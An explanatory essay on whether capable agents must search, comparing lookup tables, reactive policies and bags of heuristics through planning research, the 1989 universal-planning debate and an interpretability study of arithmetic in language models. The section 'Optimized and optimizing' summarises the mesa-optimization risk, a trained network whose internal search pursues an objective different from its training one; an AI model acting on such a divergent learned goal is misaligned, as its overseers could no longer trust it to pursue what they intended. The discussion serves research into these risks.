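# Reactive policies and bags of heuristics as alternatives to search

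## Tables, reactive policies and search

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may be in. Thermostats and chess programs both have policies. The simplest policy to describe is a lookup table, which stores a separate entry for every situation and shares nothing between entries. Other agents search, which means that when making a decision they generate several candidate actions or plans, evaluate them against an objective and choose the best. Tables become impossibly large in any rich environment, which makes it easy to conclude that a capable agent must search.

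That step leaves out reactive policies, which compute an action from the present situation, and perhaps a small memory, without evaluating candidate plans. A reactive policy typically consists of heuristics, which are rules that each apply to a class of situations and are usually right. The policy is a bag of heuristics if its action is the combined effect of many heuristics, each active in some situations, with no single algorithm behind them.

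Behaviour alone does not show which of these designs an agent has. Russell and Norvig (1995) point out in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook, that a table of what an agent does after each possible sequence of inputs can describe any agent. The table only describes the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not store it. For example, the square-root key on a calculator behaves exactly like a very long list of roots, but a program of a few lines can produce the same behaviour.

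### One robot, three policies

Suppose a robot on a 100-cell grid must carry five packages, one at a time, to a target cell. The robot, the target and each package can be in any of the 100 cells, which gives 100^7, or 10^14, situations, without counting whether the robot is already holding something. A lookup table needs an entry for each. Adding a sixth package makes the table a hundred times larger, and a larger grid requires a new table.

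A reactive policy for the same job fits on a card. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width*, give one that uses only four facts about the situation: whether the robot holds a package, how far away the nearest package is, how far away the target is, and how many packages remain. Its rules amount to this:

- With empty hands and no package in reach, take a step that shortens the distance to the nearest package.
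- With empty hands and a package in reach, pick it up.
- With a package in hand, take a step that shortens the distance to the target.
- With a package in hand at the target, put it down.

These four rules deliver every package on a grid of any size, for any number of packages. Planning researchers call such a rule set a general policy, because it solves every task in a domain whatever the number of objects. On an empty grid the robot can apply it by comparing coordinates: if the package lies to the east, go east. (Walls complicate matters, since working out a distance around obstacles can itself take something like a search, one reason why definitions of search compete.)

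Instead of such rules, a searching robot needs a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict the consequences of its actions, and a test for whether a predicted state meets the goal. Suppose the nearest package is six steps away and the target is eight steps beyond it. The shortest plan has sixteen actions: fourteen moves, a pick-up and a put-down. With six actions to choose from at each step, there are 6^16 sequences of that length, or about 2.8 trillion. A sensible search discards any state it has already reached. With one package and a fixed target there are at most 10,100 states, so the robot can easily find the plan by trying alternatives.

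The extra work of searching can produce a shorter plan. If the robot starts in the fifth cell of a row, with the target in the ninth and packages in the first and eighth, the four rules send it to the nearer package first, and the whole job takes 20 moves. Fetching the farther package first takes 14. "Go to the nearest package" is a heuristic in the full sense because it always gets the packages delivered but sometimes picks the wrong order. A search that compares complete plans would find the 14-move plan.

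Rules can also be combined with search, and more detailed rules can reduce the searching needed at run time. Drexler and colleagues show that a single rule, "reduce the number of undelivered packages", is enough if the robot searches for a way to carry it out. Two rules, "get hold of a package" and "deliver the one in hand", leave less to search for, and the four rules above leave nothing. The comparison uses a measure called width. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) relates width to the number of states a particular search procedure expands, which is at most N^k for a problem of width k with N elementary facts, such as "package 3 is in cell 17". Five packages and a robot on a hundred cells give about 600 such facts. For each subproblem, the bound is therefore about 360,000 states with one rule (width 2) and 600 with two rules (width 1), while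 the four-rule policy has width 0 and needs a single step.

### How large a table gets

A table needs an entry for every possible situation, and an agent with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2^n of them. Ten sensors require 1,024 entries, which is trivial. Fifty require about 1.1 × 10^15. At one byte per entry that is 1.1 petabytes, which a data centre can hold, but filling the table at a million entries a second would take about 36 years. Three hundred sensors require about 2 × 10^90 entries. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10^80, so each atom would have to store twenty billion entries. Even a black-and-white image of 17 by 18 pixels exceeds 300 sensors.

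Memory makes the table larger, because an agent that responds to its history needs an entry for every possible history. Ten sensors read over thirty time steps produce the same 300 bits. Russell and Norvig put the table for a chess-playing agent at about 35^100 entries, or roughly 10^154. The camera in their automated taxi example produces 50 megabytes a second, or 1.44 trillion bits an hour, so there are 2^(1.44 trillion) possible hour-long recordings.

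Besides the table's size, the textbook objects that someone must fill it in, and that an agent learning the entries one by one would need forever, since experience with one entry teaches it nothing about the next. The agent would also be lost if the environment changed in a way the designer had not foreseen. In response, the textbook first summarises portions of the table with condition-action rules, such as braking when the car in front brakes, and only later turns to search, with agents that consider the future. It treats simple rule-based agents as an intermediate design between the table and the planner, though one with a narrow range.

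### Adding without a table

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), by Hector Levesque, responds to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a book of instructions. Levesque replaced Chinese with arithmetic. In his version, a person who cannot add must find the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers using Book A, a lookup table in book form. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter that matches the first number, then the section that matches the second, and continues through the list until they reach the sum and copy it out.

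Each number has 10^10 possible values, so the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, as Levesque says. He assumes the universe has 10^100 atoms, far more than the usual estimate of 10^80, at which each atom would have to store 10^120 entries. Because order does not matter in addition, the book could list each collection of numbers just once, but this reduces its size by a factor of at most 20!, about 2.4 × 10^18, and leaves more than 10^181 entries. A partial book of 10^20 entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009, would cover one list in 10^180.

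Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and a few short procedures for using it. The person starts with the rightmost column, adds its twenty digits one after another to a running total, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. Adding one digit to a three-digit total takes three look-ups, so the whole job takes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 look-ups in a table of 100 entries. Levesque notes that one can choose a different table size. One can add in base 100 with a table of 10,000 entries and half as many columns, or in binary with a table of four entries.

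He concludes that when there isn't enough memory for a full table, anything that produces correct sums must compute them by taking the numbers apart, working on the pieces and putting the results together. This is convincing for addition, but the example doesn't show that search is needed. Each step in Book B's computation follows from the one before, and it never proposes a total and checks whether it is right.

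A philosophical precursor of Book A appears in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation by looking up each reply in a stored collection of every sensible conversation of that length. The machine would behave like an intelligent speaker but have, in Block's view, "the intelligence of a toaster", so he concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Block knew that the machine could not be built in practice. He put the number of strings at 10^1500, assuming 100 sentences with 10^15 candidates for each, but replied that a point about the concept of intelligence needs only a logically possible machine.

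McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the idea to a 1956 remark by John McCarthy. He disputes Block's verdict because an automatic procedure could in principle turn an intelligent program into such a table. Whether or not the table is intelligent, his reply separates finding answers from giving them. If a table were filled by running a search on every situation, an agent using it would have the results of search without searching itself.

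Block also sketched a smaller machine that combined a modest number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" borrowed from Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If a sentence contained "father", for example, it gave one of several stock replies about fathers. Its two hundred lines of code could respond to an unlimited number of sentences without a table of conversations or any planning, but the responses were poor, and ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it. ELIZA shows that a short set of rules can cover a vast range of situations, but it doesn't settle whether rules can cover them well.

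### What the size of the table proves

The inference under test is that no table is possible, so the agent must be searching. The premise that no table is possible is sound and can be made exact. The blog post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the size of the smallest table that could reproduce a given set of answers, even with the best possible coding of the entries. If a test uses k inputs and k outputs, all different, the table has 2k cells of log2(2k) bits each, or 2k·log2(2k) bits in total. A program one million bits long that answers about 31,400 such questions correctly is therefore too short to be a table. The bound leaves out the code for reading the table, which would make the program longer still.

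A program that acts well in more situations than it has room to list must therefore use the same parts of itself in many of them, which is possible only if the situations have something in common that those parts exploit. How the sharing works remains open. According to the post, a program that passes the test may not be computing the function the tester had in mind. A commenter describes a program that can check an answer but cannot work one out, so it tries every possible answer. In Levesque's room, that method would mean trying as many as 200 billion totals. Both this program and Book B are short and neither is a table, but only the program searches, so the size of Book A is no help in distinguishing the two.

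The argument that an agent must search because it can't use a lookup table assumes that no compact set of rules would work. This assumption is false for the delivery robot, but it may hold in some domains. The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg tried to establish it in 1989 with a counting argument against reactive planning.

### Optimized and optimizing

Whether trained models search matters in AI safety because one influential account of their risks depends on it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. The paper gives the example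 of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no algorithm and compares no options. A human designer optimized the cap by searching through possible designs, but the cap itself is not an optimizer.

The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it largely to Abram Demski. Filan adds the example of his own liver. His bank balance would be much lower without it, but nobody would call it an optimiser of his income. He wanted a definition of an optimiser that could be checked by reading a system's code without running it, and later wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

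Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, and if the resulting network also runs a search of its own, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. The danger is that the network's search may have a different objective from the one it was trained on. Suppose a maze-running agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. A mesa-optimizer might learn to search for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would plan as competently as before, but its plans would lead to the furniture. A network of heuristics can fail there too, and its failures may do harm, but it need not contain a single represented objective that organises its behaviour in new surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives,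 but they say it is unclear whether it is sufficient or even necessary.

The impossibility of tables is not enough to establish that every sufficiently capable network uses search. Hubinger and colleagues allow that training may yield "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics", and that a model which learns each output separately, as a table does, will never be a mesa-optimizer. But they also give a reason training might favour search, based on description length, the number of bits needed to write down a program or policy. Writing out every turn of the route through a long maze takes many bits, while a general path-finding algorithm takes few and works on other mazes as well. A training process that favours compressed policies might therefore arrive at the search algorithm.

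The comparison is between a search and a table of turns, but other short programs can also solve mazes. An agent that keeps its right hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer one. It will walk into dead ends and seldom take the shortest route, but its rule is shorter than the path-finding algorithm, and the agent never considers where the turnings at a junction lead.

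## How a small policy can cover a huge number of situations

The wall-following rule is short because mazes are alike in a way that it can exploit. In the winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*, Ginsberg debated whether most tasks offer anything similar with Marcel Schoppers and David Chapman, whose work he had criticised. Schoppers had coined the term "universal plan" for a policy, meaning a plan that gives an action for every situation. He wanted robots to have such plans because outside events can disrupt what they do. In his example, a robot stacks toy blocks while a baby wanders about, knocking them over or carrying them off. A robot that already has an action for every arrangement of the blocks never needs to stop and plan again.

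### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg objected to the size of such a plan and ignored the effort of working it out in advance. He knew that nobody would store the plan as a literal table, so he considered the smallest circuit of logic gates that could compute it.

Suppose the robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, which gives 2^n situations. It also has *a* actions and may perform any subset of them at once, which gives 2^a possible responses. A universal plan assigns one response to each situation, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) possible universal plans.

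The next step is to count circuits. Each gate has one output and two inputs, which have four on/off combinations. The output can be on or off for each combination, so there are 16 types of gate. A circuit of g gates has 2g gate inputs, plus a wires leading to the actions. Each of these can take its signal from any of the n sensors or g gates, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits.

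Since a circuit computes only one plan, there must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have one. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the condition

4g + (2g + a) × log2(g + n) ≥ a × 2^n.

The left side grows only a little faster than g, while the right side doubles with every added sensor. Ginsberg concluded that a typical plan needs on the order of 2^n gates, though the exact rate is nearer 2^n/n, which is still exponential. When the only choice is whether to take a single action, the condition requires about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 12 trillion for 50, and 3 × 10^87 for 300. These figures are typical of nearly all plans. With 20 sensors, circuits of 30,000 gates can compute at most one in 2^36,000 of the possible plans.

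Ginsberg used the single-action case to show that even deciding whether to move takes exponentially many gates. A designer therefore can't avoid exponential size by accepting slightly wrong actions, such as a move of 1.5 inches instead of 1.6.

Ginsberg's example was a set of nine labelled blocks that a robot must stack to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form a single tower in 9! = 362,880 orders, and there are about 4.6 million arrangements if they may form several towers. Ginsberg thought it impractical to specify an action for each arrangement, unless the sensors reported something more useful than whether a given block had another on top of it. Nils Nilsson had produced a universal plan for this task, but he used two sensors made for the purpose. One reported how much of "fruitcake" was already standing, and the other reported which block to move first in order to clear a given block.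 Ginsberg objected that, taken far enough, a sensor could report "You should take action 1 now", and the plan would be tiny only because the planning had moved into the sensors. His warning applies to any small policy, because the policy's gates may do only part of the computation.

He also considered plans that are sometimes wrong. He accepted these for playing a video game and for activities such as locomotion, where a fast response is worth an occasional mistake. He found them too rigid for tasks that require thought, because an agent with a fixed plan cannot improve its choice by thinking longer. If the baby keeps taking the first block away, for example, a person might carry both blocks over together or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is.

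Ginsberg saw that the argument also applied to planners. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so no planner of modest size can produce the right actions for an arbitrary universal plan either. He replied that people can figure out what to do, that a machine could presumably copy their methods, and that all of this depends on the environment behaving predictably. This reply weakens his argument considerably, because if the world is regular enough for a small planner to succeed, the plans that suit it are far from typical, and counting typical plans doesn't establish a minimum size for them.

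### Chapman's reply and Blockhead

Chapman's first objection in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) was that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions of any kind. It would therefore also prove that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Vision is possible because most conceivable images never occur and the rest fall into categories that take little computation to recognise. Chapman expected the relation between what an agent perceives and what it should do to have similar structure.

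His second objection was about memory. Ginsberg had defined a universal plan as a function of the current sensor readings, whereas Pengi, a program that Chapman and Philip Agre had written to play a video game, keeps some memory and can respond differently to identical readings. Chapman cited a result by John Tsotsos that a visual system with no memory, and no limits on what it may see, needs exponentially many components, while with a small memory the number grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. (Because of this memory, Chapman denied that Pengi was reactive. It does count as a reactive policy in the sense used here, which allows a small memory.)

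Memory alone doesn't refute the counting argument, because there are still far more possible plans than small machines with a little memory. It does let an agent reuse the same gates, examining one part of a scene, storing what it needs and moving on to the next. This works only if the agent can treat the parts alike, so the second objection depends on the first.

To demonstrate both, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies whatever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can form a single tower in 45! orders, or about 10^56, and Blockhead acts correctly in every configuration. By Ginsberg's formula, an arbitrary yes-or-no decision over that many situations would take about 3 × 10^53 gates, while Blockhead's central system has 152.

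The central system receives information from a visual system, which maintains a few markers, or pointers to places in the image. For each marker it reports whether the place is a block, the table or empty space, and what label any block there carries. It also reports whether two markers are in the same place. On command it can move one marker onto another, walk a marker a set distance, jump it to the next object in some direction, or find something with a given property and put a marker there. Anything without a marker is invisible to the central system. Blockhead copies a stack as follows:

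1. It puts a first marker on any block, walks it down until it reaches the table, and moves it back up one block. It then jumps the marker to the right until there is nothing further to jump to. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. It reads the label on that block and puts a second marker on a block with the same label.
3. It moves a third marker to the second, walks it up until it is in mid-air, and brings it back down one block. If the second and third markers coincide, nothing is on top of the block. Otherwise Blockhead moves the top block to a place on the table, which it keeps track of with a fourth marker, and repeats the step.
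4. It adds the cleared block to the copy, whose top it tracks with a fifth marker.
5. It walks the first marker up one block. If the marker is over empty space, the copy is complete. If not, Blockhead returns to step 2.

Blockhead never has a world model. Recording the order of 45 blocks would take 187 bits, and its central system receives only a few dozen bits at a time. It can work with so little information because it ignores details that don't affect what it does. When it digs out a block, for example, it doesn't matter which blocks are on top, because they all go on the table. Chapman blamed the explosion of situations on the usual way of describing a scene, as a complete database of which block is on which. Such a database distinguishes an enormous number of states that all require the same action.

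### How much the visual system does

The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which in Chapman's version reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. He acknowledged that this avoids most of the hard problems of vision, such as separating objects from their background and coping with noise. The operation that finds a block with a given label is the most suspicious because it searches every place in the scene in one step, although it does not search among actions or plans.

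Even so, Blockhead's visual system differs from the sensor that Ginsberg warned about. Nilsson's special sensor reported which block to move first, whereas Blockhead has to work that out by moving a marker to the top of the pile. None of its visual operations refers to stacks, goals or moves. Chapman took them from Pengi, where they served a different task, and he cited evidence that human vision has the same basic operations. The exception is reading letters, but he noted that colours would work in place of letters.

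A rough estimate also suggests that the hidden computation is modest. Comparing a five-bit label with the labels on 45 blocks takes about 400 gates, and choosing one of the matches takes somewhat more. Recognising blocks in a camera image would take far more gates, but the number depends on the size of the image and not on the number of ways to arrange the blocks. If vision needed a billion gates, the total would still be far below 3 × 10^53.

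Blockhead therefore answers Ginsberg's example, but the example was easy. Chapman called Blockhead a trivial system, written in one day to solve a trivial problem. According to *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, it is easy to find some plan for rearranging blocks, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Blockhead doesn't try to save moves. If two blocks carry the letter it needs, it may dig one out from under a tall pile even though the other has nothing on top of it.

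Chapman thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it works in only one domain, does not improve with practice, and "is blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations". He regarded these as faults of the program rather than of the approach, and hoped that learning would remove them. He thought systems like Pengi were good at getting about in the world but bad at solving problems, while planners were the reverse. He accepted that many tasks require plans, but rejected attaching a planner to a reactive system because he thought this would combine the worst features of both.

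### Caches and variables

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans by comparing them to a cache, a store of results that a computer keeps to avoid computing them again. A cache takes up space but saves time. Schoppers thought Ginsberg had argued from one extreme, where the agent stores almost nothing and computes everything when needed. Schoppers did not want the opposite extreme either, but was willing to use more space to store responses to whole classes of situations.

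In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching reactive plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had already questioned how much a cache achieves in his original article, because most of the work is likely to be in deciding what to do when nothing in the cache applies. This is a fair objection to replacing planning with a cache, since the agent still needs a planner, although it may not need it often.

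Schoppers made a stronger argument five years later in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), where he objected to the assumption that sensor readings are independent. In the blocks world, they constrain one another heavily. For example, if block A is on block B, it is not also on block C. He estimated a plan's circuit size from the number of situations that can actually occur. For w situations, an average plan still grows as w/log w, so excluding impossible situations does not by itself keep plans small. But his own universal plans grew only as N^3 with the number of blocks N, while the number of situations grows as about N^N. Doubling the number of blocks from 9 to 18 multiplies the situations by about 10^14 and the plan size by roughly eight.

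Schoppers attributed the difference to variables. A circuit with a separate sensor for each pair of blocks needs separate gates for each pair. A rule that begins "if some block x is on the block you need" applies to any x, and the agent fills in x when it looks at the scene. Blockhead's markers work the same way, since "the block under the third marker" can be any of the 45 blocks.

### Two rules that clear any block

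Blockhead comes with a demonstration, but a set of rules can also come with a proof that it works for any number of objects. The general policies introduced earlier with the delivery robot are of this kind. One of the simplest clears a chosen block, the target, by removing everything on top of it. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, write it with two features of the situation: whether the robot's hand holds a block, and n, the number of blocks above the target. The policy has two rules:

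- If the hand is empty and n is greater than zero, pick up a block from above the target, which lowers n.
- If the hand holds a block, put it down without changing n.

The hand can lift only a block with nothing on top of it, so the robot always takes the top block of the pile when it follows the first rule. The second rule requires it to put the block somewhere other than above the target, and it can always use the table.

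To see that n must reach zero, let h be 1 when the hand holds a block and 0 when it is empty, and consider 2n + h. Picking up a block lowers n by one and raises h by one, so the total falls by one. Putting a block down leaves n unchanged and lowers h by one, so the total again falls by one. The total starts as a whole number and cannot go below zero, so the robot must stop after at most that many actions. With an empty hand and three blocks above the target, it stops after six actions, and with three million blocks, after six million.

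The robot also can't stop too early. If its hand is full, the second rule applies, because there is room on the table. If its hand is empty and n is greater than zero, the first rule applies, because every pile has a top. So the robot can stop only when its hand is empty and n is zero, which means the target is clear.

The second rule must not change n, because otherwise the robot could pick up the top block, put it back on the pile, and repeat this forever. Bonet and Geffner also point out that the proof that the rules stop doesn't depend on what the two features mean. If n were the number of crates in a lorry, the same proof would show that the robot eventually stops unloading. Showing that it stops at the goal does require knowledge of the domain. In general, a policy solves a set of tasks exactly when it always has a next step until it reaches the goal, never enters a state from which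 the goal is unreachable, and never loops.

The rules distinguish four kinds of situation, depending on whether the hand is full and whether n is zero. When the hand is empty, all 4.6 million arrangements of nine blocks fall into two classes. The policy is small because it abstracts, treating situations alike whenever their differences do not affect the action.

Ginsberg's question about sensors arises here too, because n is not a raw reading. Bonet and Geffner's method uses a general grammar to build features from the domain's basic relations, such as one block being on another, and a few logical operations. A block is above the target if a chain of "on" relations leads from it down to the target. An agent can find and count these blocks by following the chain, in no more steps than there are blocks, and without considering any sequence of moves.

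*On Policy Reuse* (Bonet, Drexler and Geffner, 2024) extends general policies with registers, which each hold a pointer to an object, and compares them to Chapman's visual markers. One of its policies puts a chosen block on another using 14 rules, two registers and nine memory states. It points one register at whichever of the two blocks has something on it, moves the other register up the pile to the top, and removes the block there, much as Blockhead does with its third marker. A version without registers needs only four rules, but it relies on a feature that counts the blocks above either of the two. A designer can thus reduce the number of rules by using richer features. Bonet and colleagues also note that the computational value of such pointers had been in doubt, and see their benefit in letting one policy call another and specify which objects to work on.

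Their Towers of Hanoi example shows how much an agent can do with one bit of memory. The puzzle is to move a tower of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. If the number of disks is odd, the agent can solve it by alternating between two kinds of move. The first moves the smallest disk one peg to the left, or from the first peg round to the third. The second is the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The agent only has to remember which kind of move comes next and compare the top disks on the three pegs. With 21 disks there are about 10.5 billion positions, and the agent makes the 2,097,151 moves of the shortest solution without looking ahead.

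### Learned general policies

People wrote the rules in these examples, but programs can also find them. In *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) give a program all the possible states of a few small tasks, along with a pool of candidate features. The program looks for the simplest set of features from which it can build a policy that solves all of these tasks. For block-clearing, it found nearly the policy above, with a third rule for when the hand is holding the target, and the researchers proved that this policy works for any number of blocks. Simplicity matters because a policy built from complicated features could fit the examples by singling out individual states, as a table does.

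An earlier method for learning such policies had to represent every state of its training tasks, which limited it to a few hundred states and features. Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method starts from example plans that a conventional planner supplies. It then chooses features that separate good steps from bad ones, while ensuring that the resulting rules cannot loop. It handles millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features but, unlike the earlier method, is not guaranteed to find a policy over the available features whenever one exists.

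Learned rules can also cope with unpredictable disturbances like Schoppers's baby. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) covers problems where an action may have more than one outcome. One policy in the paper builds any required arrangement of blocks using three counts: how many blocks are stacked, how many are on a block where they don't belong, and how many still have to go above a block that is now free. The paper includes a proof that this policy solves every solvable task in its domain. If an action has an unexpected result, the policy applies its rules to the new situation.

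The broadest results so far come from rules that a language model wrote. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra propose policies for standard planning domains, including deliveries, lifts and satellites. A second copy of the model looked for tasks on which a proposed policy failed, and the first copy then revised the policy. This produced 43 policies, ten for one benchmark and 33 for another. Some domains required policies with points where the program must try alternatives, but 32 of the 43 policies had no such points.

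The 32 policies without such points solved all 810 test tasks in the first benchmark and 676 of 690 in the second, without backtracking. The best conventional planner tested solved 586 and 531, respectively. It could not study each domain beforehand, so the comparison shows the value of preparation as much as the value of rules.

Most of these policies have fewer than 30 rules. The one for rearranging blocks has five, and the largest has 88. With a few exceptions, the training tasks had at most 65 objects, while test tasks had up to 19,615. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues proved that every policy stops on every task, but their proof that it reaches the goal covers only the training tasks. In testing, all 14 failures came from one domain, Grid, where the policy solved 16 of 30 tasks.

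Neural networks can also learn general policies, though without readable rules. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained a network that represents objects and the relations between them and scores each available action. Training involved search, but the trained network can act without it by taking the highest-scoring action. After training on tasks with at most 29 blocks, it solved all 90 block-stacking tests, the largest of which had 488 blocks. The network does not compute the state that an action would lead to, so scoring every action is a one-step search only on a loose definition.

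Adding search at test time lowered success on the blocks tasks from 100% to 79%, within the search limits that Aichmüller and colleagues set. They explain that the network is better at ranking the actions available in one situation than at comparing situations far apart, which a search must do. But on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a wrong push can leave a box stuck for good, search raised success from 14% to 32%.

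A single network can also serve several domains. *GADAR* (2026) presents a policy trained on seven planning domains that solves 58.3% of the test tasks without search, compared with 59.3% for models each trained on one domain.

A policy without search can score poorly even in a domain that doesn't require search. Aichmüller and colleagues' network solved only 24% of the tests in Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, whereas the language model's 28 rules solved all of them, also without search. The network's design limits it to features built from relations between two objects at a time, but Rovers depends on relations among three or more. When Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues stopped the language model from using features based on these larger relations, its policies for Rovers and three other domains had to start trying alternatives, although all four domains are tractable.

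## How many learned heuristics combine into one decision

The hand-written policies above apply one rule at a time. A trained neural network can have thousands of rules active at once, some of which favour different outputs. The network combines them by addition. When a rule's pattern is present in the situation, the rule adds weight to some outputs and may subtract weight from others. The network then chooses the output with the largest total.

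In symbols, let a_i(x) be how strongly rule i responds to situation x, and let w_i(y) be the weight that the rule gives to output y. Then

score(y) = a_1(x) × w_1(y) + a_2(x) × w_2(y) + …

and the policy chooses the y with the highest score. Any layer of neurons computes sums of this form, even in a network that carries out a tidy algorithm, so the formula alone does not make a policy a bag of heuristics. The rules must also be simple and fallible, with no single algorithm behind them.

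### Three rules for braking

Suppose a driving program on a fast road must choose between braking and keeping its speed. It has three rules:

- If the brake lights of the car ahead are on, add 3 points to braking. If they are off, add 3 points to keeping speed.
- If the gap to that car is under 30 metres, add 2 points to braking. Otherwise add 2 points to keeping speed.
- If the gap is shrinking, add 4 points to braking. Otherwise add 4 points to keeping speed.

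Braking is the right choice in all four of these situations:

| Situation | Lights | Gap | Change in gap | Braking | Keeping speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car with broken brake lights slows down 15 metres ahead | keep 3 | brake 2 | brake 4 | 6 | 3 |
| A car 60 metres ahead brakes for a queue | brake 3 | keep 2 | brake 4 | 7 | 2 |
| A car 15 metres ahead has only just touched its brakes | brake 3 | brake 2 | keep 4 | 5 | 4 |
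| A car with broken brake lights has stopped 60 metres ahead | keep 3 | keep 2 | brake 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each rule is wrong in one of the first three situations, but the other two rules outweigh it. The program can cope with broken lights or a long gap alone, but in the last situation they occur together and it wrongly drives on. If each rule were wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, two or more would be wrong at once in 2.8% of cases, so the combination would err less than a third as often as any single rule. The advantage shrinks if the errors tend to coincide, as they might in fog.

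Changing the weights only replaces one error with another. If the last rule counts for 6 points instead of 4, the program brakes for the stopped car but no longer brakes for the car that has just touched its brakes. Adding a rule such as "If the car ahead is standing still, add 2 points to braking" works better. It corrects the last situation without changing the other three, although it would also apply to a car parked at the roadside.

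Some decisions cannot be made by adding up rules that each depend on only one part of the input. Suppose a network must report whether the sum of two numbers is odd, and each rule depends on only one of the numbers. Let f(a) be the points for "odd" from rules that depend on the first number, a, and g(b) the points from rules that depend on the second, b. A positive total means "odd" and a negative total means "even". Then f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) must both be negative, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are even, while f(0) + g(1) and f(1) + g(0) must both be positive, because 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 are odd. This is impossible because both pairs of totals have the same sum, f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), which cannot be both negative and positive. Some rule must therefore depend on both numbers. Networks achieve this with layers, where rules in early layers pick out features of each number and rules in later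 layers respond to combinations of those features.

### Arithmetic in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for rules of this kind in four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four are transformers, the usual design for language models, which pass each token, or piece of text, through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information between places in the text, and a block of neurons, which process the information at each place.

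The researchers gave the models problems such as "226-68=", with numbers up to 300 and the four basic operations. Llama3-8B treats any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it had to produce the whole answer in one step, with no written working. To find the components responsible, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They used only problems that the model answered correctly.

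In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. These parts account for 96% of the model's performance, measured by how close the correct answer's score comes to the highest score. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of each layer) are enough, or 3,200 neurons for each operation.

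Nikankin and colleagues then compared the problems that activated each neuron most with lists of problems that fit a simple pattern, and counted a match if the two overlapped by more than 60%. They matched 91% of the neurons. Some respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, some when it leaves a certain remainder on division, and some when it has certain digits in certain places. A few respond when the two numbers are equal, and some of these promote the answer 0 for subtraction.

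For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it adds a little to the score of every number in that range. No single rule of this kind can identify the answer, 158, but a few combined can. For example, 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7.

To test whether the model depends on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the type's pattern, and by less on other problems. They also switched off, for each problem, the neurons whose patterns it fit. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns it did not fit. The second test is more convincing because the researchers used the numbers in each problem to predict which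 neurons the model would need.

The classification has weaknesses. An overlap of 60% allows many exceptions. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the patterns by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human ideas on the model. They warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

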